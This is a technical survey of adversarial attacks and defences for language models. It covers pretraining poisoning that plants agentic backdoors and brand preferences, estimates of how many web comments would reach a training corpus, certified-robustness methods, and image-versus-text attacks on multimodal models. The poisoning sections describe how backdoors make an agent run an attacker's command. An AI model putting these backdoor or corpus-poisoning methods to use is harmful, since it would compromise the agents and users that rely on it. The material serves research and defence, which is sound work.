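Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried a harder attack than making a model produce gibberish. Their backdoor made an agent (a model that carries out tasks by issuing commands to a computer) issue a command chosen by the attacker. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into agents in three stages: fine-tuning on example answers, training on preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

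The table gives the success rates after all three stages for two triggers, A and B, averaged over three training runs. Hu and colleagues tested about 1,000 prompts with 32 attempts each. In their main measure, a prompt is a success if any of the 32 attempts produces the command.

| Parameters | A: any of 32 attempts | A: single attempt | B: any of 32 attempts | B: single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
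| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The abstract's figure of roughly 92% for the largest model is how often the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. In a single attempt, the agent issued it about half the time. The 32-attempt rate makes sense as a measure if many users run the same agent and the attacker needs only one success.

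Later training barely weakened the backdoor. For the largest model and trigger A, the success rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. It was only 30.2% straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the prompt format. Models trained without poison never issued the command, and the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks. When Hu and colleagues wrote the poisoned documents differently, trigger A succeeded on only 3.2% of prompts with the largest model, and trigger B on almost none.

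The attack success rate rose with model size in every configuration, but it varied a lot between runs. With trigger A, it ranged from 24.4% to 83.5% across the three 1.7-billion-parameter models. All three model sizes were trained on the same corpus with equal amounts of poison, so comparing them can't show whether the share or the number of poisoned documents matters.

In single runs of the largest model with trigger B, lowering the poisoned share from 0.1% to 0.01% (50,000 documents) cut the backdoor rate from 20.0% to 0.8% of prompts. With 2,500 documents, the rate was 1.4%. The backdoor never appeared in five further runs with 250 documents, which covered all three model sizes.

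These 250 documents contained far less text than those of Souly and colleagues. Based on the published shares, each had only about 200 tokens, for a total of 50,000 compared with 420,000. The run with 2,500 documents, or 500,000 tokens, is closer in volume. It produced a backdoor that survived all the later training but rarely worked.

The results do not contradict a constant number either. They show that 250 short documents are too few for this behaviour, but the constant may be much higher. To test this, someone would have to find a number of documents that is sufficient and hold it fixed while the corpus grows. One pair of results fits neither a constant number nor a constant share. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with 50,000 poisoned documents in 40 billion tokens reached 20.8% with trigger B, while models of the same size averaged 4.0% with about ten times as many documents and four times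 the share. The 20.8% comes from a single run, so chance may explain much of the difference.

Fine-tuning experiments in *SilentCall* (2026) also suggest that the constant number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. The experiments tried to plant a hidden misuse of software tools in a 4-billion-parameter model, using different numbers of poisoned and clean examples across 161 runs. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples succeeded, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. The share of poisoned examples did not predict the outcome. The threshold is at least ten times the 50 to 90 examples that taught GPT-3.5 to switch to German, though the two experiments used different models and training methods. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold, compared with a hundredfold in the GPT-3.5 experiment,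 so this is a weaker test of whether clean data dilutes the poison.

### Preferences planted without a trigger

An attacker may also want to change a model's responses to all users. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on text that favours one company over a competitor, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the preferred company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so 52% to 55% of the time.

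The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens per parameter, with poison shares of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. Multiplying the share by the size of the corpus gives the approximate number of poisoned tokens:

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Share | Rise in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65 million | 0.001% | 3.0 |
| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 |
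| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 |

The smallest model and one 11 times its size shifted by similar amounts when trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens, although the poisoned share of their training data differed tenfold. When the share was 0.001% for both, the larger model shifted nearly four times as much. Other results match less closely. The 1.3-billion-parameter model shifted by 11.2 points with 520,000 poisoned tokens, while the 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points with 600,000. Overall, the number of poisoned tokens predicts these results better than the share does, perhaps because clean web text seldom compares the two companies so directly. The poison for each pair of companies consisted of only 40 short texts repeated many times, and an equal volume of varied text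 might work differently.

Much of the effect disappeared after fine-tuning on clean conversations. At the 0.1% share, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. Larger models therefore kept less of the planted preference, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. The experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the reason, but fine-tuning on conversations may change how a model answers ordinary questions without changing its response to a trigger that the conversations never contain.

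### Damage to the model as a whole

Poison can also simply make a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Here the clean data competes with the poison on every page, so the share is the natural budget. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied how this damage grows with the poisoned share ε. They measured it as the relative rise in perplexity on clean text:

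Δ(ε) = perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model − 1

If poison raises the perplexity from 20 to 21, Δ is 0.05.

In a smooth model, the damage should grow with the square of the share. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, the clean data has the loss θ²/2 and the poison has the loss (θ − 1)²/2. Training minimises the mixture:

(1 − ε) · θ²/2 + ε · (θ − 1)²/2

The minimum lies at θ = ε, so the poison moves the parameter in proportion to its share. But the clean loss has zero slope at its minimum, θ = 0, so moving the parameter by ε raises it by only ε²/2. With 1% poison the rise is 0.00005, and with 2% it is four times as large. Halder and colleagues prove the same for any number of parameters if the losses are smooth enough to be written as power series and the clean loss curves in every direction at its minimum.

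When Halder and colleagues pretrained language models with different shares of poison, the damage Δ approximately followed a power law in the share ε, Δ ≈ C · εᵃ, rather than this rule. The exponent a was not a whole number and changed with model size and training time. The larger a is, the more dilution protects the model. Cutting the share to a tenth of its original value reduces the damage to a hundredth if a is 2, to a tenth if a is 1, and only to about a third if a is 0.5.

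Their proposed explanation involves heavy-tailed data, in which rare extreme values contribute much of the total. Suppose the chance that a value exceeds t is t^(−q). With q = 2, one value in 100 exceeds 10 and one in 10,000 exceeds 100. A learner can protect itself against poison by capping every value at some limit τ, but the cap also removes information from the rare large values in the clean data. Apart from constants, with plenty of data the total error for q = 2 is:

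(1/τ + ετ)²

The term 1/τ is the error from cutting off clean values, and ετ is the influence of the poison. The best cap is τ = 1/√ε, which gives an error of 4ε. With 1% poison, the best cap is 10 and the error is 0.04. With 0.01% poison, the best cap is 100 and the error is 0.0004. Reducing the poison a hundredfold therefore reduces the error a hundredfold, whereas under a smooth model the error would fall ten-thousandfold.

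For other values of q, the exponent is 2 − 2/q, which approaches the smooth value of 2 as the tail gets lighter. If the learner has only a few examples of each feature of the data, a single poisoned example can outweigh all the clean examples of its feature, and the exponent becomes q/(q + 2). For q = 2, that is 0.5 instead of 1. Simulations of this simplified learner matched both formulas.

Language models have no explicit cap, but Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts as one. Training quickly adjusts the parameters in directions where the loss curves sharply but takes much longer in flat directions, so the flattest ones are still largely unlearned when training stops. Their measurements on a model with 168 million parameters suggest that the flatness of these directions is heavy-tailed. They present the link to real language models as a hypothesis, which also requires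 training to stop near the time when the two sources of error balance.

Some of the measurements may have a simpler explanation. If training stops before the clean optimum, the damage also includes a term proportional to ε, and over a narrow range of shares the sum of a linear and a squared term can look like a power law with an exponent between 1 and 2. Halder and colleagues argue that a linear term alone can't explain their results, but acknowledge that small shares need more experiments. They used larger shares than backdoor studies do, so it isn't safe to extend their power law to 250 documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens.

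### From a web page to the corpus

All these experiments put the poison directly into the training data. An outside attacker has to get it there through the web, and much of what appears on web pages never reaches a corpus. Graf and colleagues estimated the losses for text posted in public comments. Their method, HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(filters keep the page)

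They estimated the factors as follows:

1. They searched 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and detected comment sections on 3.4%.
2. They replaced existing comments in stored copies of pages with test text and ran a standard program that extracts the main text. It kept 71.9% of the test comments.
3. They applied the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training corpus. General rules on length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, filters for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the rest, which leaves 5.5%.

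The product 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 is about 0.13%. No text in advertisements got through, because the stored copies of pages contain only empty slots where the advertisements would load.

To get n documents into the corpus, an attacker has to try about n/0.0013 pages. For 250 documents that is roughly 190,000 pages, and Graf and colleagues give a range of 100,000 to 1 million to allow for lower inclusion rates. Nearly all of these attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skipped such pages would need only about 6,300 comments if every site accepted them, but many sites would block them with spam filters, moderators or compulsory accounts. To avoid harming anyone, Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, so they could not measure how often these protections work.

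The figure of 250 is also for much longer documents. The test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 of them contain about 3% as many tokens as the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used. The next table applies the 0.13% rate to three possible requirements.

| Requirement | Comments in the corpus | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| 250 comments | 250 | 190,000 |
| 420,000 tokens, as in the gibberish experiment | 8,400 | 6 million |
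| 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, as in the main agent experiment | 2 million | 1.5 billion |

The type of text also matters. The 0.13% rate applies to readable questions and answers, and a quality filter might treat gibberish differently. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. In a test of this step, about two thirds of planted claims survived, but the rewriting removed the signal of a gibberish attack. Text that plants a preference is therefore the most likely to reach the corpus, but fine-tuning removed most of its effect in the experiments by Graf and colleagues.

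Other developers' crawlers and filters may let through more or fewer poisoned comments than Dolma 3's did. A developer could also block this route by removing comments before the other filters run, or by giving less weight to pages where anyone can post. Neither measure would stop an attacker who publishes the text on their own website, a case the estimate does not cover.

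## Proving that small edits cannot change the output

A model that withstands every known attack may still fail against a stronger search. A certificate does not depend on how well anyone searches. It is a proof that no change in the perturbation set S alters the model's output on a particular input:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ ∈ S

Here f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. When S contains all changes up to some size, the certified radius is the largest size for which the proof holds.

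A successful attack gives an upper bound on the size of the smallest harmful change, and a certificate gives a lower bound. If a search finds a harmful change of nine words and a certificate has a radius of four, the smallest harmful change is between five and nine words. But a certificate only guarantees that the model's label won't change, and that label may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly with a certified radius of at least a given size.

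### Interval bounds over synonyms

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, produced certificates against synonym attacks. Their perturbation set lets every word in a text change to any of up to eight similar words, independently of the others. A typical IMDB film review then has about 10^31 permitted versions, too many to test. Their method, interval bound propagation, instead calculates a range for every number inside the network:

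1. For each word, take the embeddings of all permitted replacements and record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.
2. From these ranges, compute the smallest and largest value that each number in the first layer could take.
3. Continue layer by layer until the score of each label has a range.
4. If the lowest possible score of the correct label is above the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of replacements can change the result.

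Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 0), and an edit may replace it with "decent" at (1.5, 0.5) or "fine" at (1.2, −0.3). The first coordinate then lies between 1 and 1.5, and the second between −0.3 and 0.5. Suppose also that the classifier's score is twice the first coordinate minus the second, and that any score above zero means "positive". The score must lie between 2 × 1 − 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 1.5 + 0.3 = 3.3, so neither replacement can change the label from "positive". The three words score 2, 2.5 and 2.7, so the computed range is wider than necessary. This is because the bounds also cover combinations of coordinates that match none of the three words.

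Interval arithmetic can give ranges that are too wide because it treats each occurrence of a variable as independent. If x lies between 0 and 1, x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 1. This excess width builds up from layer to layer. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that the ranges grow exponentially with the depth of the network and are too loose to use on BERT.

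Jia and colleagues kept the ranges narrow by training for it. Their objective mixes the ordinary loss L with U, the upper bound on the loss that the intervals give:

(1 − κ) · L + κ · U

The weight κ starts at zero and rises during training. When tested with a search for harmful synonyms, the resulting models classified 75% of texts correctly on both IMDB and the SNLI entailment task. Accuracy was 8% on IMDB and 41% on SNLI after ordinary training, and 35% and 71% when altered texts were added to the training data. The search can't change a label that is proven to hold, so at most 75% of texts have both a correct label and a proof. All of these networks were small, with few layers. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used the same technique for replaced characters as well as synonyms.

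### Counting insertions and deletions

Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) point out in *CERT-ED* that a certificate that covers only word replacements no longer holds if an attacker inserts a single word. They therefore measure changes by edit distance, as the Charmer attack does, but count insertions, deletions and substitutions of words instead of characters. "The film was good" and "Well, the film was good" differ at every position if compared word by word, but their edit distance is 1.

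Edit distance ignores meaning. "He hates cats" is one word substitution away from "He likes cats", so a sentiment classifier with a certified radius of 1 on either sentence must give both the same label and get at least one wrong. Large radii are desirable only for tasks in which a few words don't determine the answer, such as recognising spam.

### A certificate from random deletion

*RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) obtained certificates for edit distance through randomised smoothing, which averages a classifier's answers over random changes to its input. The method deletes each word of a text with probability p, classifies what remains, repeats this many times and returns the most frequent label. The certificate applies to this whole procedure, called the smoothed classifier, not to the classifier inside it. Developers usually train the inner classifier on texts with random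 deletions, because an ordinary classifier does badly on them.

Let P be the probability that the inner classifier gives the correct label after random deletions. Suppose the attacker inserts r words. The random deletions remove all of them with probability p^r. When that happens, what remains of the original words is just as random as it would have been without the attack, so the classifier is still right with probability P. In the worst case it is wrong whenever an inserted word survives. The new probability P′ of the correct label therefore satisfies:

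P′ ≥ p^r · P

If there are two labels, the correct one wins as long as P′ is above one half. With p = 0.9 and P = 0.95, P′ is at least 0.9^6 × 0.95 = 0.505 after six insertions, so the label cannot change. After seven, the lower bound is 0.454, which is too low to guarantee the label. The proof holds for any inserted words in any positions. It does not use the classifier's parameters, so it applies to networks too deep for interval bounds.

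If the attacker deletes r words instead, the argument is reversed. Random deletion removes those same r words from the original text with probability p^r, and the remaining fragment is then exactly the kind that random deletion produces from the shortened text. The classifier errs on 5% of fragments of the original, so even if all these errors fell on fragments without the r words, its error rate on fragments of the shortened text would be at most 0.05/p^r. This bound stays below one half for up to 21 deletions.

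For the fragments left after r substitutions to match, the random deletions must remove the r old words from the original and the r new words from the altered text. All other outcomes have a total probability of 1 − p^r, and in the worst case the classifier is right about the original text and wrong about the altered text in every one of them. Huang and colleagues prove that no mixture of r edits gives a weaker guarantee than r substitutions.

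| Edits by the attacker | Lower bound on P′ | Edits covered when p = 0.9 and P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| insertions only | p^r · P | 6 |
| deletions only | 1 − (1 − P)/p^r | 21 |
| any mixture | P − (1 − p^r) | 5 |

CERT-ED extends the method to tasks with more than two labels, where the correct label only has to beat the runner-up. If P₂ is the runner-up's probability, the certificate covers any r edits as long as p^r is at least 1 − (P − P₂)/2. With p = 0.9, P = 0.6 and P₂ = 0.2, that allows two edits, whereas requiring the correct label to keep more than half the probability would allow at most one.

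### Sampling error and the ceiling on the radius

Even a 100-word text has about 10^30 possible fragments, so the tester cannot calculate P exactly and estimates it from a random sample. In the experiments with CERT-ED, the tester uses 1,000 random fragments to choose the label and a fresh set of 4,000 to estimate P. The tester then replaces P in the formulas with a lower confidence limit, a value that the true P exceeds with 95% confidence.

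If the classifier is right on 3,800 of 4,000 fragments, the estimate is 0.95 and the lower limit is about 0.944, so the certificate still covers six insertions. If it is right on 950 of 1,000, the estimate is the same but the lower limit is about 0.937, so the certificate covers only five. The guarantee is also no longer absolute, because for any given text there is a chance of up to 5% that the sample produced a radius that is too large.

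The deletion rate limits the radius, however many samples are taken. Even if the classifier is right on every fragment, a certificate against all kinds of edits requires p^r to be at least one half, where p is the deletion rate and r is the radius. That caps the radius at 6 for a deletion rate of 90%, 13 for 95% and 68 for 99%. Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on a detector of malicious Windows programs, with bytes in place of words, and the median radius equalled the cap at all three rates. At 99.5%, the median was 137 bytes, and accuracy fell from 98.9% to 96.5%. Checking every program within 128 bytes of a given one would take more than 10^308 runs of the detector, while the certificate takes a few thousand.

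Deleting 99.5% of a program of several hundred thousand bytes still leaves plenty to examine, but a 200-word review would be left with a single word. CERT-ED's most successful settings for text deleted between 80% and 95% of the words. The median radii were 2 words for news topics and film reviews, 6 for spam and unreliable news, and 8 for satirical news, whose articles were the longest at 385 words on average.

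### Matching the deletion rate to the length

A fixed rate therefore wastes the potential of long texts. Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, let the rate rise with the number of words n:

deletion rate = the larger of 0.9 and 1 − k/n

For film reviews, k is 23, a tenth of the average length in words. A 230-word review therefore loses 90% of its words. A 1,000-word review loses 97.7%, so it also keeps about 23 words, and the ceiling on its radius rises from 6 edits, at a 90% rate, to almost 30. Reviews shorter than average also lose 90%, because a lower rate could leave them with a radius of zero.

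The simple proof no longer works because every inserted or deleted word also changes the deletion rate. If an attacker adds ten words to the 1,000-word review, the rate rises slightly and short fragments become more likely. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier's correct answers fall on the fragments whose probability drops the most. Their algorithm then tests every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions for one edit, two edits and so on, until the output might no longer be the correct label.

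A second version, AdaptDel+, groups the texts by length. For each group, it searches for the number of words to keep that gives the largest certified radius while certified accuracy stays above a set threshold.

The table compares the two versions with CERT-ED at a fixed rate of 90%, using RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, as the inner classifier. Each cell gives the accuracy on unaltered texts and, in brackets, the average certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. The published table misnames the film review and spam datasets, but other results in the paper identify them.

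| Dataset | Task | Without deletion | Fixed rate | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | star rating, five levels | 69.3% | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
| IMDB | film reviews | 93.5% | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
| SpamAssassin | spam | 98.0% | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| LUN | unreliable news | 99.2% | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

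Adapting the rate lowers accuracy by at most about three points compared with the fixed rate. Most of the loss comes from deletion itself, which lowers accuracy on the Yelp ratings by more than ten points. A few words may separate a three-star review from a four-star one, and most fragments no longer contain those words.

Huang and colleagues report that the average radius rose by more than 50%. Compared with the fixed rate, the gain averages about 71% for AdaptDel+ but only 23% for AdaptDel. Almost all of AdaptDel+'s gain comes from spam and unreliable news, where the fixed rate had nearly reached its maximum radius of 6. Part of that gain may come simply from deleting more words. When the researchers raised AdaptDel's minimum rate to 95%, its average radius for spam reached 11.58, close to that of AdaptDel+, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 97.7%. A fixed rate of 95% might have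 done nearly as well.

They also report that the number of altered texts covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. That increase corresponds to about five more edits, because each additional edit multiplies the number of possible texts by more than a million, given the many positions to edit and the large vocabulary.

Computing a certificate takes about two to four seconds per text on a data-centre graphics processor. AdaptDel is usually faster than the fixed-rate method because its inner classifier processes shorter fragments.

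Attacks can still succeed outside the radius. On 200 film reviews, the synonym attack TextFooler reduced the accuracy of the AdaptDel classifier from 86.0% to 48.5%. The accuracy of a classifier trained with FreeLB, which adds worst-case noise to the embeddings, fell from 94.0% to 10.0%. Random deletion therefore helps well beyond the few edits it can certify. But TextFooler was limited to 3,000 queries per review, and nobody had adapted it to a classifier whose answers vary at random, so a better attack would probably reduce AdaptDel's accuracy further.

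### Certificates for a large language model

Because randomised smoothing only needs a model's answers, it can be applied to commercial language models whose parameters are secret. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *CluCERT*, used it on ChatGPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old, to certify labels against replaced words. Their method has five steps:

1. A language model ranks the words of the input by importance and drops the least important.
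2. The program keeps a random selection of the remaining words and replaces the others with synonyms. It does this 1,000 times.
3. It groups the resulting texts by meaning and discards all but the largest group.
4. ChatGPT-3.5 answers each text in that group, and the most frequent answer wins.
5. The program calculates a radius from the vote.

The radius depends on how often the random selection avoids the attacker's changes. Suppose the shortened input has 20 words, the program keeps 5 of them, and the attacker has replaced one. The program leaves out the replaced word in 75% of selections, so at most 25% of the samples can be affected. Call this share Δ. With two labels, the correct one is safe if:

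P − γ · Δ > 0.5

The factor γ is the highest probability that a change to a kept word changes the answer.

CluCERT's average radius was 1.58 words for sentences from film reviews (SST-2), 3.51 for news topics (AG News) and 1.16 for school mathematics problems (GSM8K). For the mathematics problems, the final number served as the label. The average radii for RanMASK, an earlier method that replaces some words with blanks, were 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80. CluCERT was about 6.8 times as fast as a method that has a language model fill in the blanks.

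However, these radii depend on assumptions that an attacker might break. The safe value for γ is 1, but Wang and colleagues set it to roughly P, assuming that whether the program keeps an altered word is approximately independent of the model's answer. In the example, if P is 0.7, a γ of 1 leaves 0.45, which gives no certificate, while a γ of 0.7 leaves 0.525, which gives a radius of 1.

The proof also requires both inputs to produce the same samples whenever the program drops the altered words. Replacing those words with blanks ensures this, but replacing them with synonyms doesn't seem to, because the attacker's word may have different synonyms from the original. Finally, the radius applies to the shortened input, and a change to the full text could affect which words the first step keeps. The CluCERT radii are therefore better read as estimates than as proofs.

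### Why a prompt is harder than a label

Voting works only when separate answers can match. Answers to mathematics problems can match because only the final number counts, but if a chatbot wrote an essay for each of 4,000 fragments of a prompt, probably no two essays would be the same. A developer could certify a filter that classifies prompts as "allowed" or "refused", but the certificate would not cover what the chatbot writes in response to allowed prompts.

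The size of the edits is another obstacle. GCG's token strings are often 20 tokens long. To certify a filter against 20 inserted tokens when P is 0.95, p^20 × 0.95 must exceed one half, which requires a deletion rate of about 97%. That would leave about three tokens of a 100-token prompt, and a filter can rarely judge a request from so few.

Many attackers also write the whole prompt themselves, so there is no original text to count edits from. Even when there is an original, a paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning. That puts it far outside any radius in the experiments above, so a proof that covers five edits doesn't show whether a paraphrase would change the output.

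### Votes over separate parts of the training data

A vote can also give a certificate against poisoned training data. In what Levine and Feizi named deep partition aggregation, the developer splits the data into parts that share no examples, trains one model on each part and lets the models vote on the label.

Suppose there are 100 models, of which 60 vote "positive", 35 "negative" and 5 "neutral". An attacker who changes one part of the data can affect only the model trained on it. At worst, that model switches from "positive" to "negative", which narrows the lead of 25 votes by two. After changes to 12 parts, "positive" still wins by 48 votes to 47. A thirteenth could reverse the result. In general, if the winner has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂, changes to k parts can't overturn the result as long as:

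2k < n₁ − n₂

This certificate has no sampling error and holds whatever the poisoned examples contain. However, each example must be assigned to a part based only on its own content, for instance by a number computed from its text. If the developer assigned examples by their position in the dataset, one insertion could shift all the later ones into different parts. Training must also be reproducible, so that a model changes only if its data does. Adding an example then affects one part, while editing one may affect two, because the edited example can move to a different part.

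This guarantee is hard to obtain for a large language model. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. If 250 added documents all landed in different parts of the corpus, they could switch 250 votes and cut the winning answer's lead by 500. The lead must therefore exceed 500, which takes at least 501 models even if they all agree. Splitting a corpus of 10 trillion tokens among 501 models leaves about 20 billion for each, enough for only about 1 billion parameters under the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The models would need no more training text in total than a single large one, but each would be far less capable, and the developer would have to run all 501 for every answer. Free-form answers would again rarely agree well enough for a vote.

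The proof is also very conservative, because it counts a model's vote as lost if its part of the data contains even one poisoned document. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor in a single model. If the same held for each of the 501 models, an attacker would need more than 25,000 documents to win a majority of 251. Splitting the data may therefore protect much better than the certificate guarantees, but that estimate is based on experiments with one kind of backdoor and is not a proof.

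The method takes less compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining, since the datasets are much smaller and every model can start from the same pretrained one. The certificate then covers only the fine-tuning data, because poison in the shared pretraining data could change all the votes at once.

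## Attacking one model through an image and through text

An attacker can aim for the same output through either an image or text when a model accepts both, so comparing the two attacks can show what difference the discreteness of text makes. In many of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a sequence of vectors, and a small network converts them into the form of token embeddings. The language model processes them together with the embeddings of the user's words. The vectors from a picture don't have to match any token in the vocabulary.

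### The gap in 2023

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, compared image and text attacks on open models of the time. The attacks aimed to make the model produce one to three tokens of abusive language. In the text attacks, they could add 30 tokens before or after the user's question. They could not change the marker that opens the model's turn, so it always came between their tokens and the reply. They tried GBDA (the continuous relaxation by Guo and colleagues) and ARCA (a stronger relative of HotFlip and the universal-trigger search).

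| Model | ARCA, before the question | ARCA, after it | GBDA, before the question | GBDA, after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Vicuna, the only one of the three with training against such output, resisted at least 92% of the attacks.

The image attacks used projected gradient descent on the token-forcing loss, starting from an image of random noise. They succeeded every time on all four models tested, within 500 steps. Two of the four were versions of Mini GPT-4, which passes the encoded image to Vicuna with Vicuna's parameters frozen, so the image attacks succeeded on much the same language model that had withstood nearly all the text attacks.

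The attack changed the pictures only slightly, with an average ℓ2 size ranging from 0.86 for the model LLaVA to 3.91 for LLaMA Adapter. If the pictures had 224 by 224 pixels with values from 0 to 1, each value would typically change by less than 3 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, even for LLaMA Adapter. Carlini and colleagues describe LLaVA as ten times as vulnerable as the others, but the factor appears to be three to five, judging by these sizes.

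The two attacks differ in other ways besides the discreteness of text. The text attacker chose 30 tokens, while the image attacker could adjust about 150,000 numbers. An image can also give the language model vectors that no text could produce. The text searches may have missed strings that would have worked.

To test this last possibility, Carlini and colleagues built tasks with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different strings in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. The token after "Barack", for example, is almost always "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack", the model is likely to produce a closing bracket. Each task was to find a string that led to one of these rare tokens. ARCA solved 11.1% of the tasks and GBDA 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens as the known solution, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The low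 success rates on Vicuna were therefore weak evidence that it was robust.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text search would succeed against such models. GCG, published later in 2023, supports this conjecture. In tests by Cherepanova and Zou, it made Vicuna produce most of the harmless Wikipedia texts chosen as targets. But it needed 256,000 model evaluations per target, while the image attack needed at most 500 gradient steps. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but much of the original gap between image and text attacks seems to have come from the amount of computation the search required.

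### Pixels and tokens in the same search

An attack called *GhostPrompt* (Zeng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) searches over both kinds of input at once, which makes the difference easy to see. The aim is a string of tokens that makes a model give a fixed reply, such as "Yes", whatever picture accompanies the question. A string optimised for one picture often fails with another, so Zeng and colleagues train it against pictures altered to resist it:

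min over strings s of the average, over pictures x, of max over δ of L(x + δ, s)

Here L is the token-forcing loss on the reply. The inner step raises L by adding a small multiple of the gradient's sign to the pixels, which produces another image. The outer step lowers L by adjusting the string, which requires a continuous relaxation like GBDA's. When the search ends, the highest-scoring token at each position is selected from the relaxation.

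Zeng and colleagues report success rates more than 30% higher than earlier text attacks, with about 70% less computing time. Both the image step and the text step use gradients, but only the text step must end with tokens from a finite list.

### When the model itself turns pixels into tokens

Some newer models also convert pictures into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* that this does not make pictures as hard to attack as text.

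A discrete image tokenizer computes a sequence of vectors h₁, …, h_T from the image. It then replaces each vector with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors, and uses that entry's index as the token. TiTok, one of the tokenizers in the study, represents a 256-by-256-pixel image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 entries.

Suppose a codebook has one entry at (0, 0) and another at (1, 0). A picture's vector at (0.4, 0) is nearer to the first. If a change in the pixels moves the vector to (0.45, 0), the token stays the same, but if it moves the vector to (0.6, 0), the token changes. The token's number therefore has no useful gradient, because it stays constant and then jumps. The vector before rounding changes smoothly with the pixels, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues attack that instead:

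max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ∑ ‖hᵢ(x + δ) − hᵢ(x)‖₂², summed over i = 1, …, T

In the example, moving the vector to (0.45, 0) gives a score of 0.0025, and moving it to (0.6, 0) gives 0.04. The search doesn't require labels, a codebook or access to the language model that receives the tokens.

Discrete tokens protect a model only if they restrict what the attacker can submit. An attacker using text must round the perturbation to real tokens, because the model accepts nothing else, but an image tokenizer does the rounding itself after the attacker has submitted an ordinary picture.

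Changing the tokens is not enough to mislead the model, however. With a limit of 4/255, even attacks that failed to change TiTok's classification altered an average of 125 or 126 of the 128 tokens. Different codebook entries can apparently represent similar visual content, as synonyms do in text, but replacing 125 words in a 128-word review would leave almost nothing of the original.

A model that describes pictures using another tokenizer, UniTok, was also easy to steer. To make it describe a different scene, Bhagwatkar and colleagues altered a picture to minimise the distance between its vectors and those of a second picture. With changes of at most 4/255, the model described a bowl of fruit as a Samoyed dog and a train as a panda. With access to the whole model, they could also use the token-forcing loss to make it produce a chosen sentence, such as a caption announcing a stock market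 crash for a photograph of a tennis player. These are selected examples, and the study gives no success rate for forced captions.

### What robust training achieves for images

Bhagwatkar and colleagues then trained the tokenizers on worst-case noise:

min over θ of the average, over pictures x, of max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ∑ ‖hᵢ(x + δ; θ) − hᵢ(x; θ₀)‖₂²

The new tokenizer learns to represent the altered picture as the original tokenizer, with its parameters θ₀ frozen, represents the unaltered one. The vectors therefore keep their meaning, and the rest of the system can stay unchanged. Training took one pass through ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using the labels.

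The table shows the results for UniTok. The ImageNet columns give classification accuracy. The other two columns give average accuracy on three sets of questions about pictures. A 7-billion-parameter language model answered these questions using UniTok's tokens.

| Limit in training | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, attacked at 4/255 | Questions, unaltered | Questions, attacked at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
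| no robust training | 67.3% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 6.4% |
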